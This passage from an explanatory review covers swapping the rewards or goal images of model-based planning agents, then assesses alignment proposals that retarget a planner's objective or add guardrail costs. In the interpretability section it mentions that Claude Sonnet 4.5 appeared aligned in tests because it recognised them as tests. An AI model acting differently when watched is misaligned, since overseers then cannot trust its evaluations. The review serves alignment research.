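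The self-predictive loss is almost the same as EfficientZero's. For reconstruction, Anand and colleagues penalised the worst pixel in each image as well as the average error, which should increase the penalty for ignoring small objects. Reconstruction most strongly favours keeping details the old reward didn't need, yet it helped least on new levels. A designer who chose a loss by its score on the original goal might therefore choose the wrong one for a reward swap.

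The added losses helped only when the training data were varied. They made little difference with 10 training levels but gave a large improvement with 100 or more. The contrastive version also matched MuZero's final score with a third of the data. In the game Chaser, Anand and colleagues decoded latent states five steps ahead. The decoded states from ordinary MuZero no longer showed the character's exact position, while those from the version with reconstruction still did.

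The results were different on new tasks. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door. Anand and colleagues trained agents from camera images on 10 or 45 of these tasks and tested them on others. They then fine-tuned the agents by continuing to train the same networks on 10 million frames of the new tasks. The table gives success rates. The Q-learning agent has no model but otherwise resembles MuZero.

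| Training tasks | Agent | New tasks, before fine-tuning | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference before fine-tuning. It slightly raised the final success rates, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit when they measured performance across all of fine-tuning. Pretrained agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch.

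Before fine-tuning, the agent is tested zero-shot and never receives the new reward, so these results don't test a reward swap. The agent acts with a reward predictor, value function and policy prior learned on the old tasks. It can succeed if the images show what to do, or if an old behaviour happens to work. A failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the transition model would support planning for the new reward.

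Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons for the weak transfer:

- The data came from pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere.
- The task losses may lead the model to represent mainly what those tasks needed.
- The agent has to discover the new reward before it can plan for it.
- The agent sees only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to work out what the task is.

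Swapping the reward would remove the last two problems, since the designer supplies the reward, but not the first two, which concern the model itself.

### Exploring first and fine-tuning afterwards

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) addressed the first problem by letting MuZero explore without a task. Their agent adds the self-predictive loss to MuZero's loss.

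During exploration, the reward comes from random network distillation, which favours unfamiliar observations. There is no task reward, but the agent still trains with MuZero's reward, value and policy losses. The reward output learns to predict novelty, the value function learns to estimate future novelty, and the policy prior learns which actions lead to it. A designer who then gave the agent a task would have to replace these parts, as in any other MuZero agent, because they were trained to seek novelty.

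Walker and colleagues instead kept the trained weights and fine-tuned them on the task reward. The agent had to encounter this reward through its own actions, whereas Sekar and colleagues relabeled Plan2Explore's exploration data with the new reward.

To find out when a model helps, the researchers ran each phase with either MuZero or a Q-learning agent of similar design. The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then had 1 million steps with the task reward.

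| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The score favours a wide range of achievements. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, and N is the number of achievements, the score is

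S = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

With two achievements, an agent that always unlocks one and never the other scores about 9, while an agent that unlocks each in half its episodes scores 50. The percentages cover all episodes during fine-tuning, so learning faster also raises the score.

Using MuZero in both phases gave by far the best result. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 without any exploration phase, but the MuZero agent had the advantage of 150 million earlier steps in the game. It had the same advantage over MuZero trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues set no limit on exploration because they wanted to compare methods of transfer, so their results don't show that exploring first saves experience overall.

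The second environment, RoboDesk, isolates the reward better because nothing else changes between exploration and fine-tuning. A simulated arm works at a table with a fixed set of objects. Exploration with MuZero helped the agent learn faster, most clearly on harder tasks such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf, and less clearly on easy ones such as opening a drawer. It didn't improve the final success rate over training from scratch. The agent didn't gain most on the tasks it had most often completed by accident while exploring, so the transfer probably didn't depend on curiosity happening to lead the agent to the right tasks.

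In Meta-World, the benefit was small and had disappeared after about 20 million of the 85 million fine-tuning frames. Agents that had explored with Q-learning did worse than an agent trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues note that the test tasks contain objects that were absent during exploration. The agent can still use what it learned about how the arm moves, but its knowledge of the old objects may be useless. This is also another possible explanation for Anand and colleagues' results on Meta-World, where the new tasks changed more than the reward.

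### Whether the policy or the dynamics transferred

Walker and colleagues then kept different parts of the agent trained through exploration and reset the rest before fine-tuning it on Crafter. They first kept only the encoder, then kept one more part each time.

| Part added to those already kept | Effect on learning the task |
|---|---|
| Reward and value outputs for the current state | No visible change |
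| Policy prior for the current state | Clear improvement |
| Dynamics function | Further improvement |
| Reward, value and policy outputs for predicted states | Small further improvement |

Both the policy prior and the dynamics function helped. The experiment doesn't show which helped more, because no condition kept the dynamics function without the policy prior. The reward and value outputs had learned to predict novelty, so it makes sense that they contributed nothing to a task with a different reward.

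The benefit of the old policy prior complicates attempts to separate competence from a goal. A prior learned from curiosity tends to move towards objects and manipulate them, which helps an agent that has to find an unknown reward. It may also keep the search to actions for which the model is accurate, as He and colleagues found in MuZero. Walker and colleagues suggest that agents like Plan2Explore, which discard the exploration policy, could gain from keeping it. But a prior that had learned one task very well could hinder the search after a reward swap, and this experiment didn't test such a prior.

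### XTRA: from some Atari games to others

Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained EfficientZero on several Atari games and fine-tuned it on another. Their method, XTRA, first trains a separate agent on recorded play from each game, then trains one network to reproduce all the agents' value and policy predictions. That network is then fine-tuned on 100,000 steps of the new game. Meanwhile, it keeps training on the old games, with more weight on those that push its parameters in the same direction as the new game does.

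The main experiment used five shooting games and five maze games. For each game, the agent pretrained on the other four of the same kind. Scores are scaled so that EfficientZero trained from scratch scores 1.

| Version of XTRA | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| No data from old games during fine-tuning | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| No pretraining | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Equal weights for all old games | 1.38 | 1.04 |
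| Full method, before fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The mean gain was 23 per cent, but results varied widely between games. The score rose by 71 per cent on Centipede but fell by 18 per cent on Amidar. Scores rose by an average of 36 per cent on shooting games and 11 per cent on maze games. The high mean for equal weights comes mostly from one game, Demon Attack, where the score was more than four times EfficientZero's.

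Fine-tuning without the old games produced only a small gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since early data from poor play in the new game can overwrite what the network has learned. Their remedy keeps the old goals in the training loss, which is acceptable for learning faster but would be a strange way to replace an agent's goal.

When Xu and colleagues transferred only the encoder, the agent did slightly better than one trained from scratch. Adding the dynamics function produced most of the total gain, and adding the value and policy outputs made no significant difference. The old policy did help in Walker and colleagues' experiment, probably because their agent had explored the same kind of world it was later tested in, whereas a policy for one Atari game is seldom right for another.

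For pretraining to help, the games also have to be similar. When the agent pretrained on maze games and then learned shooting games, it did no better than EfficientZero trained from scratch. Changing games replaces the images and the dynamics along with the reward, so this failure isn't evidence against swapping the reward within one environment, and the successes are only indirect evidence that such a swap would work.

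### TD-MPC2 and its successors

TD-MPC2 has a self-predictive loss by design. Its model learns to predict its next latent state, the reward and the value, without reconstructing observations. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained one agent on 80 control tasks with different bodies and goals. Each task has an embedding e, a list of numbers that the agent learns along with everything else. The transition model and the score of a plan are

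z′ = d(z, a, e)

score = Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ, e) + γᴴ Q(z_H, a_H, e)

where z is the latent state, R the predicted reward, Q the value function and H the number of planned steps. The sum runs over the steps before H. The encoder and policy prior also receive e. Changing e therefore redirects every part of the agent at once, with no old value function left behind. This works for the 80 tasks in training, and the largest model, with 317 million parameters, averaged 70.6 out of 100 on them.

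A new reward has no embedding e. If the designer changed only R, the old value function would still supply most of a plan's score, as in MuZero. Replacing R, Q and the policy prior would remove the explicit goals, but the encoder and transition model also take e as input. The designer would have to keep e set to an old task's value and hope that the model's predictions didn't depend on that task's goal. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem because its world model has no access to the task label.

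The learned embeddings give some reason for hope because they group tasks mainly by body and objects, and less by goal. For example, walking and running with the same body tend to lie close together. The transition model may therefore use e mostly to identify the body.

Hansen and colleagues didn't try such a swap. They pretrained a smaller TD-MPC2 agent on 70 tasks and fine-tuned the whole agent on 10 others. After 20,000 steps of new experience, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. They expect that an agent will need several orders of magnitude more training tasks to perform new ones zero-shot.

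Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, replaces the learned embedding with a written instruction, which a frozen language model turns into numbers. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained it on 200 tasks in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*. They chose not to identify tasks by number because a number can't describe an unseen task. Observations alone aren't enough either, since they can show several objects without showing which one the robot should move. Newt also learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, and its policy prior imitates them.

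Newt can take a written instruction for a new task, but the instruction doesn't specify the reward function, so the reward predictor, value function and policy prior all have to generalise from the wording. Other multitask planners can't accept a new task even as a written instruction. *UniZero* (2024), a MuZero-style agent trained on eight Atari games, has separate decision and dynamics outputs for each game, so a new game would need new ones. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) builds on UniZero and also trains the world model, policy and value networks together.

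In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well Newt handles unseen tasks. They compared it with MR.Q, the agent from Chang and colleagues' search experiments. MR.Q learns to predict the results of its actions but doesn't plan with those predictions. Both agents trained on 200 tasks for 10 million steps, a tenth of the usual amount for this benchmark. The table gives their average normalised scores on 28 other tasks.

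| New experience on each task | Newt | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Neither agent could do much from the instruction alone, but both learned quickly once they had new experience. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the internal representation that prediction produces, not from planning. Walker and colleagues' results on Crafter suggest the opposite, because an agent that explored with MuZero did much better when it also fine-tuned with MuZero than with Q-learning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is more typical.

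MR.Q's results show that an agent can relearn quickly without searching its model. Fast fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a designer could use an agent's existing transition model to plan for a new reward.

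## Planners whose models never saw a reward

Some planning agents are trained without a reward, so there is none to replace. They learn how an environment behaves from recorded images and actions, and receive a goal only when they start to plan. Dreamer 4's world model learns the same way in its first training phase. The goal is usually an image of the result the designer wants. These agents have no reward predictor, value function or policy, so the designer can change the goal just by supplying a new image. They have worked on real robot arms, but almost always with goals that an image can show.

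### Planning towards a goal image

An encoder turns each image into a latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state. A search then looks for the plan whose predicted result is closest to the latent state of the goal image:

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_T is the latent state predicted after the last action of the plan, and z_g is the encoded goal image. Some systems sum absolute differences instead of squared ones. Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does, then carry out the first action or first few actions and plan again. The planners that Tian, Wen and Li found exploiting model errors also work this way.

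The predictor learns to match its output to the encoding of the next recorded image. If the encoder trains on the same loss, the two can reduce it to zero by giving every image the same latent state, a failure known as collapse. Designers prevent this by freezing an encoder already trained on other images or by adding a loss that keeps the latent states varied.

Freezing the encoder also helps with the lamp problem. Unlike EfficientZero's encoder, a frozen one can't lower the loss by discarding information about the lamp. If its latent states show whether the lamp is on, the loss stays higher unless the predictor learns what the switch does.

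### DINO-WM

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, a frozen image encoder that represents each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers. They trained a predictor for each environment on between 1,000 and 18,500 recorded trajectories. The recorded actions were random in the two navigation environments and noisy replays of expert demonstrations in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

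For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the world models of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same data without rewards and used them to plan towards the same goal images. The table shows success rates over 50 pairs of starting points and goals.

| World model | Maze | Two rooms with a door | Two-jointed arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 without reward | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
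| TD-MPC2 without reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DreamerV3 learned a model good enough for navigation from image reconstruction alone. TD-MPC2 doesn't reconstruct images, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its failure to the missing reward signal. Removing the reward from an agent's training therefore makes its model goal-neutral only if something else keeps the latent state informative.

DINO-WM also needed a lot of data. On Push-T, it succeeded in 8 per cent of trials after training on 200 trajectories, 48 per cent after 1,000 and 92 per cent after 18,500. It succeeded in 82 per cent of trials when the wall and door were in new places, but only 34 per cent when the block had a new shape. Computing each plan with 10 rounds of 100 candidates took 53 seconds on one graphics processor.

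### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real robots. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latent states instead of images. Their encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes actions as input, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no task or success labels.

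They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. It searched only one action ahead, evaluating 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds per action. The table compares the system with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot behaviour and also receives a goal image. Each figure covers 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
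| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes per action and never completed the pick-and-place task.

The pick-and-place results depended heavily on human help. The agent received three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and switched between them after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done the long-range planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

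### Planning from a single image

A planner that minimises distance to a goal image can get stuck if it is given only the final image. To move a cup, the arm may first have to move away from its position in that image, which increases the distance. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this by adding a second predictor that covers longer stretches of time. A small network compresses the actions in each stretch into four numbers. The planner searches over these compressed actions to reach the final goal, and the first latent state it predicts becomes the target for an ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planner. The models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings.

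| Planner | Goal images | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, original tests | Three | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with hierarchical planning | One | 70% | 60% |

The same method raised success at opening and closing drawers from 30 to 70 per cent, and DINO-WM's success on Push-T from 17 to 61 per cent when the goal was 75 steps away. It matched or beat single-level planning with as little as a third of the computation. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains such a hierarchy together with its encoders, and outperforms single-level planning with less computation.

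*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relied on scale instead. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and was trained with a frozen encoder on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single goal image, the system grasped objects with a real arm in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. Planning took several seconds on multiple graphics processors. The hierarchical planner was tested in a different set-up, so the pick-and-place figures don't show which method is better.

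In simulation, Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between the robot arm and its target. Small models left the arm stuck behind the appliance, while larger models with more training moved it around. Performance on this task improved reliably with scale only after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

Other successors improve the model without making it so large. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together, with an added loss that pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution to prevent collapse. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on recorded trajectories in a few hours on one graphics processor, and encodes each image as only 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on the two-jointed arm, but did slightly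 worse at moving a cube and worse in a simple two-room environment.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects. It succeeded in 86.1 per cent of trials on a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of V-JEPA 2. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor, while keeping its encoder and its measure of distance to the goal image, raised its success rate to 58.3 per cent. This suggests that much of V-JEPA 2.1's weakness was in how it predicted the effects of actions.

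### Planning compared with policies learned in advance

An agent can also use reward-free recordings to learn a policy that takes the goal as an input, so it needs no search when given a goal. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with planning on 23 datasets from two kinds of navigation task. Its planner, PLDM, trains its encoder and predictor together. PLDM scores a plan by adding up the distance to the goal at every step, not only the last.

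Four of the five methods it is compared with learn to reach goals sampled from the recordings. HIQL, GCIQL and CRL do this with reinforcement learning, and GCBC imitates the recorded actions. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

In the main task, a dot has to travel between two rooms through a door. The good data contained 3 million steps of fairly direct movement, and the dot went through the door in about 35 per cent of the recordings. Sobal and colleagues then made a dataset of the same size in which the dot never went through the door.

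| Method | Good data | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planning) | 80% | 34% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |

With good data, planning came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the other methods benefit from skilled behaviour in the recordings, while PLDM uses them only to learn the dynamics. Planning did better as the data got worse in other ways:

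- **Little data.** With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded in almost half the trials, more than any other method. HILP needed the most data.
- **Short recordings.** The longest routes take about 90 steps. When recordings lasted only 16, the four goal-reaching methods failed, because they had never trained on distant goals. PLDM and HILP could combine short pieces into a long route.
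- **Random movement.** When the dot moved aimlessly and stayed near its starting point, PLDM and HILP again held up best.
- **New mazes.** After training on as few as five maze layouts, only PLDM reliably found its way through new ones. On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded in at least 97 per cent of trials.

Planning took about 100 times longer than GCIQL, at 13.4 seconds per episode against 0.12. An episode has 200 steps, so planning took only 0.07 seconds per step, but the environment and the model are both very small.

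These are simple navigation tasks, and Sobal and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to physical robots. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* extends the comparison to Push-T. With goals 25 steps away, DINO-WM with ordinary planning succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 55 per cent for HIQL and 25 per cent for HILP. At 75 steps, DINO-WM fell to 17 per cent and HIQL to 20 per cent. Hierarchical planning raised DINO-WM's success rate at 75 steps to 61 per cent.

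### Turning a new reward into a policy without search

HILP belongs to a family of methods known as zero-shot reinforcement learning, the main rival to planning with a reward-free model. These methods do the long-range calculation before the reward arrives. Universal successor features, which Jeen describes, extend successor features from a single policy to a whole family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z. Policy z learns to do as well as possible under the reward that weights the features by z. Forward-backward representations learn the features too. One network, F, summarises where the agent will go after an action if it then follows policy z, and another, B, summarises the routes that lead to a state. When a reward r arrives, the designer computes z from the recorded states, and the agent acts at once:

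z = average of r(s) B(s) over the recorded states

chosen action = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

The designer can use any reward that depends on the state, not only one for reaching a target. But z has a limited length, so it can't represent every reward exactly. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains that, with successor features, the agent follows the best policy for the part of the reward that the features can express.

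*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared many such methods, and forward-backward representations did best overall. Successor features depended heavily on the choice of basic features, and only one way of constructing those basic features worked reliably. Sobal and colleagues didn't test forward-backward representations, so their study doesn't show how planning compares with the 2022 paper's strongest method. Their study suggests a weakness of learning policies in advance, since HILP failed in new mazes where PLDM could plan a new route.

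### What remains tied to a goal

Recordings without rewards still reflect the goals of whoever made them. The people who controlled the robot arm for V-JEPA 2-AC's training data mostly picked things up and put them down, and the tests required much the same movements. On Push-T, the hierarchical planner's goals came from trajectories recorded in the same way as the training data, so success there is little evidence that it can reach unusual goals. Missing one kind of experience can matter a lot, as when PLDM dropped from 80 to 34 per cent without recordings of the doorway. Zhou and colleagues propose adding exploration, which Plan2Explore uses to collect broader data.

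A planner seems to depend less than an imitating policy on which tasks people recorded. In RoboJEPA's real-arm trials, π0.5, an imitating policy that takes written instructions, completed pick-and-place 53 per cent of the time but never lifted an object when asked only to lift it. RoboJEPA's largest model succeeded in 27 per cent of pick-and-place trials and 50 per cent of lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's training data. Lifting is part of pick-and-place, though, so the planner's training recordings contained the movement it needed.

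These planners are also limited by what the encoder keeps. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patches with its single summary of the whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90 to 44 per cent, but success in the maze barely changed, so testing on the maze alone would not have revealed the problem. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, but not significantly when it changed colour. This suggests that colour has little effect on its latent states, which would make it hard to plan for a goal such as turning on a coloured light. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that an encoder can avoid collapse and still omit physical quantities that planning needs. Training the encoder to predict those quantities improved planning.

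A goal image is restrictive because someone has to produce a picture of the finished task before the agent has done it. For RoboJEPA's tests, the researchers moved the arm through a set motion and placed the object by hand. The picture may also specify more than the designer cares about. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the image has to show the arm somewhere, and the planner will choose actions to match the arm's position too.

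Distance to the goal image can also be a poor measure of progress, as the arm stuck behind the appliance shows. Some newer systems therefore learn part of the cost. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) adds a learned score for the whole predicted path, trained partly on plans that failed when the agent carried them out. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also learns a goal cost. Such a cost can accept new goal images, but it may work badly for goals unlike those it was trained on, much as an old value function does.

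### A reward that no image can show

An image of the goal can't fully describe a reward such as "go fast but never touch the wall." A still image doesn't show speed, and an image of the end of a journey doesn't show whether the robot touched the wall on the way. The instruction also rules out many states without specifying where the robot should finish.

If a planner's cost depends only on the final distance to the goal, nothing else affects how the search ranks plans, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out. Suppose one plan scrapes the wall twice and ends exactly at the goal, with a cost of 0, while another avoids the wall and ends slightly off, with a cost of 0.1. The planner chooses the first. Adding a penalty of 1 for each contact raises the first plan's cost to 2, so the planner chooses the second.

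The search could use such a penalty without any change to the world model. But the designer would need to detect contact from the latent state, probably with a small network trained on labelled images. This is the same work as training a new reward predictor for PlaNet, with the same problems. The encoder may not preserve the small difference between nearly touching the wall and touching it. If the people who made the recordings avoided collisions, the model will also have few examples of contact.

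Sobal and colleagues came closest to testing a different kind of reward. Using the models trained on good data, they gave the dot the new task of avoiding a chaser that always took the shortest path towards it. For PLDM, they only reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner maximised the distance to the chaser's position. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept further away. The four goal-reaching methods couldn't attempt the task because they can only approach a given state.

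This changed the objective without further training, and the new objective depended on the whole path. But the cost function still measured distance to one encoded state. It had no term for speed or walls, and in the two-room environment hitting a wall only stops the dot.

The main robot tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, the hierarchical planner and RoboJEPA all used goal images, as did the planning tests of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. In RoboJEPA's obstacle task, the appliance blocked the arm's way, so the arm had to go round it even though the cost did not penalise contact. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* comes closer to a general reward, because its added predictions of physical quantities let a planner take explicit rules into account. On a real robot, *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) uses the world model to plan a route towards the goal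 image and separate navigation software to avoid obstacles.

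## Proposals to align an AI by replacing its planner's objective

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. Three proposals from 2022 would do this by keeping the AI's knowledge of the world and changing its planner's objective, much like a reward swap. In one, researchers would look for a planner that has formed inside a trained network. In the other two, they would build the planner by hand, with a separate place for the objective. The agents in the earlier sections test several of the assumptions behind these proposals, though on far simpler goals.

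### Retargeting a search process

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes two assumptions about a future AI. One is that training gives it an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. This relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, which can work on many different goals. Wentworth's plan, "Just Retarget the Search", then has three steps:

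1. Find the internal concept that matches the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for ways to achieve that concept.

If this worked, designers would set the AI's goal directly, so it couldn't end up with a different goal from the one they chose, but they would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth expects they would need to write the target in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and to retarget repeatedly during training while the search is still forming. He doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

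Finding the concept and the search would take very good interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a trained network. Some researchers now have more modest aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes such a change by Neel Nanda's team. Nanda was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that appeared perfectly aligned in tests because it had recognised them as tests. Detecting this is useful, but a much smaller task than rewiring a search. Wentworth has kept the idea of retargeting the search. It is the last step of his "median happy trajectory" in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), and his December 2025 update still links to the original post.

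### Inferring a person's goals from the world model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written in a research training programme under Wentworth, avoids having to find the search by writing it by hand. It assumes that the first very capable AI will resemble EfficientZero, with a larger world model and a stronger search. The AI should serve one person, the operator, and the procedure is as follows:

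1. Train a world model only to predict observations.
2. Find the operator inside the model and estimate the policy that the operator follows.
3. From that policy, infer the operator's utility function, which gives a score to each sequence of latent states.
4. Attach a search that picks the actions whose predicted consequences score highest.

Step 1 differs from EfficientZero, which also trains its model on reward, value and policy. A model that only predicts observations is closer to Dreamer 4's model after its first training phase.

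Step 3 favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator seems good at maximising. In one version, the probability of a utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy scores at least as well as the operator under U]

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Suppose one candidate takes 10 bits and a random policy matches the operator once in 1,000 tries. Another takes 15 bits, but a random policy matches the operator only once in 100,000. The second is 32 times less likely on simplicity and 100 times more likely on skill, so it comes out about three times as probable.

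The formula would score a chess program even higher, because its goal is simple and random play almost never matches it. Step 2 therefore has to separate the operator from every other goal-seeking process in the model, and the proposal's developers acknowledge that no one knows how to do this in a neural network. They tried the inference only on a very small example. They came to doubt that AI like EfficientZero would reach general intelligence, and came to see unintended goals in the learned parts as the main problem.

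### LeCun's cost module

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's proposed architecture, which has six modules: perception, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module and a configurator. The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate "discomfort", and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

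A later version separates the task from safety. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun adds immutable guardrail objectives to a task objective that measures how far the result is from the goal. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

C(s_T) + Σₜ G(sₜ)

where C is the task cost of the final predicted state s_T, and G is the guardrail cost of each predicted state along the way. To give the system a new task, a designer replaces C and leaves G alone. V-JEPA 2-AC and similar planners already work with a replaceable C, in the form of distance to a goal image.

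LeCun holds that this makes an AI controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He has since put the claim more strongly, arguing in a reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that such a system "must" fulfil its goal and obey its guardrails by construction (quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). His examples of guardrails in August 2025 included subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as "Don't run people over", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

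The formula in the slides doesn't support that "must", because it adds the guardrail cost to the task cost. A plan that breaks a guardrail at a cost of 5 and has a task cost of 2 totals 7, so the planner would choose it over a safe plan with a task cost of 10. Treating guardrails as strict limits would prevent this trade, but the limits would still apply only to predicted states. A planner that rejects any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone would still accept a plan with a 5 per cent chance if the world model put it at 0.1 per cent.

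All three proposals depend on the same premises, though the last one is mostly implicit:

| Premise | Retarget the Search | *Finding Goals in the World Model* | LeCun's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective sits in one replaceable place | The learned search takes its goal as an input | The search uses a separate utility function | The task cost is separate from the other modules |
| The model represents the intended concept | The AI has a concept such as user intention | The operator can be found in the model | Costs and guardrails can be computed from predicted states |
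| The model is accurate where the new objective leads | The search can plan for the new target | Predictions hold for the plans the operator would prefer | Predictions hold for every plan the search considers |

### Goals stored in the heuristics

A planner can't check every plan, so it needs heuristics to decide which ones to consider. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an AI's skill may lie mostly in which plans it generates rather than in how it chooses among them. If the heuristics were learned for the old goal, retargeting the final choice wouldn't help much.

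Wentworth replied that a planner can generate heuristics for whatever goal it has by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a useful guide wherever the goal is. In the corridor of 101 cells, a rule that computes the distance from any cell to any goal would likewise need only the new goal's position.

Shah then distinguished two designs. If the whole AI is one search for one goal, training is likely to fill it with heuristics for that goal. If the AI instead calls a search routine on many subproblems, the routine has to accept different goals. Wentworth meant the second design and would retarget only the outermost call, so the AI would still set its own subgoals. Shah found this plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail there, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training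 tasks.

Results from the planning agents tested so far mostly support Shah's view. MuZero's value function and policy prior are heuristics for one goal, and its performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced its guided search with one that tried actions in order, even with a perfect simulator. Planners that use distance to a goal image have the kind of general heuristic that Wentworth describes. They can be given a new goal and use it immediately, but the heuristic can lead to bad plans. With RoboJEPA's smaller models, for example, the arm got stuck behind an appliance.

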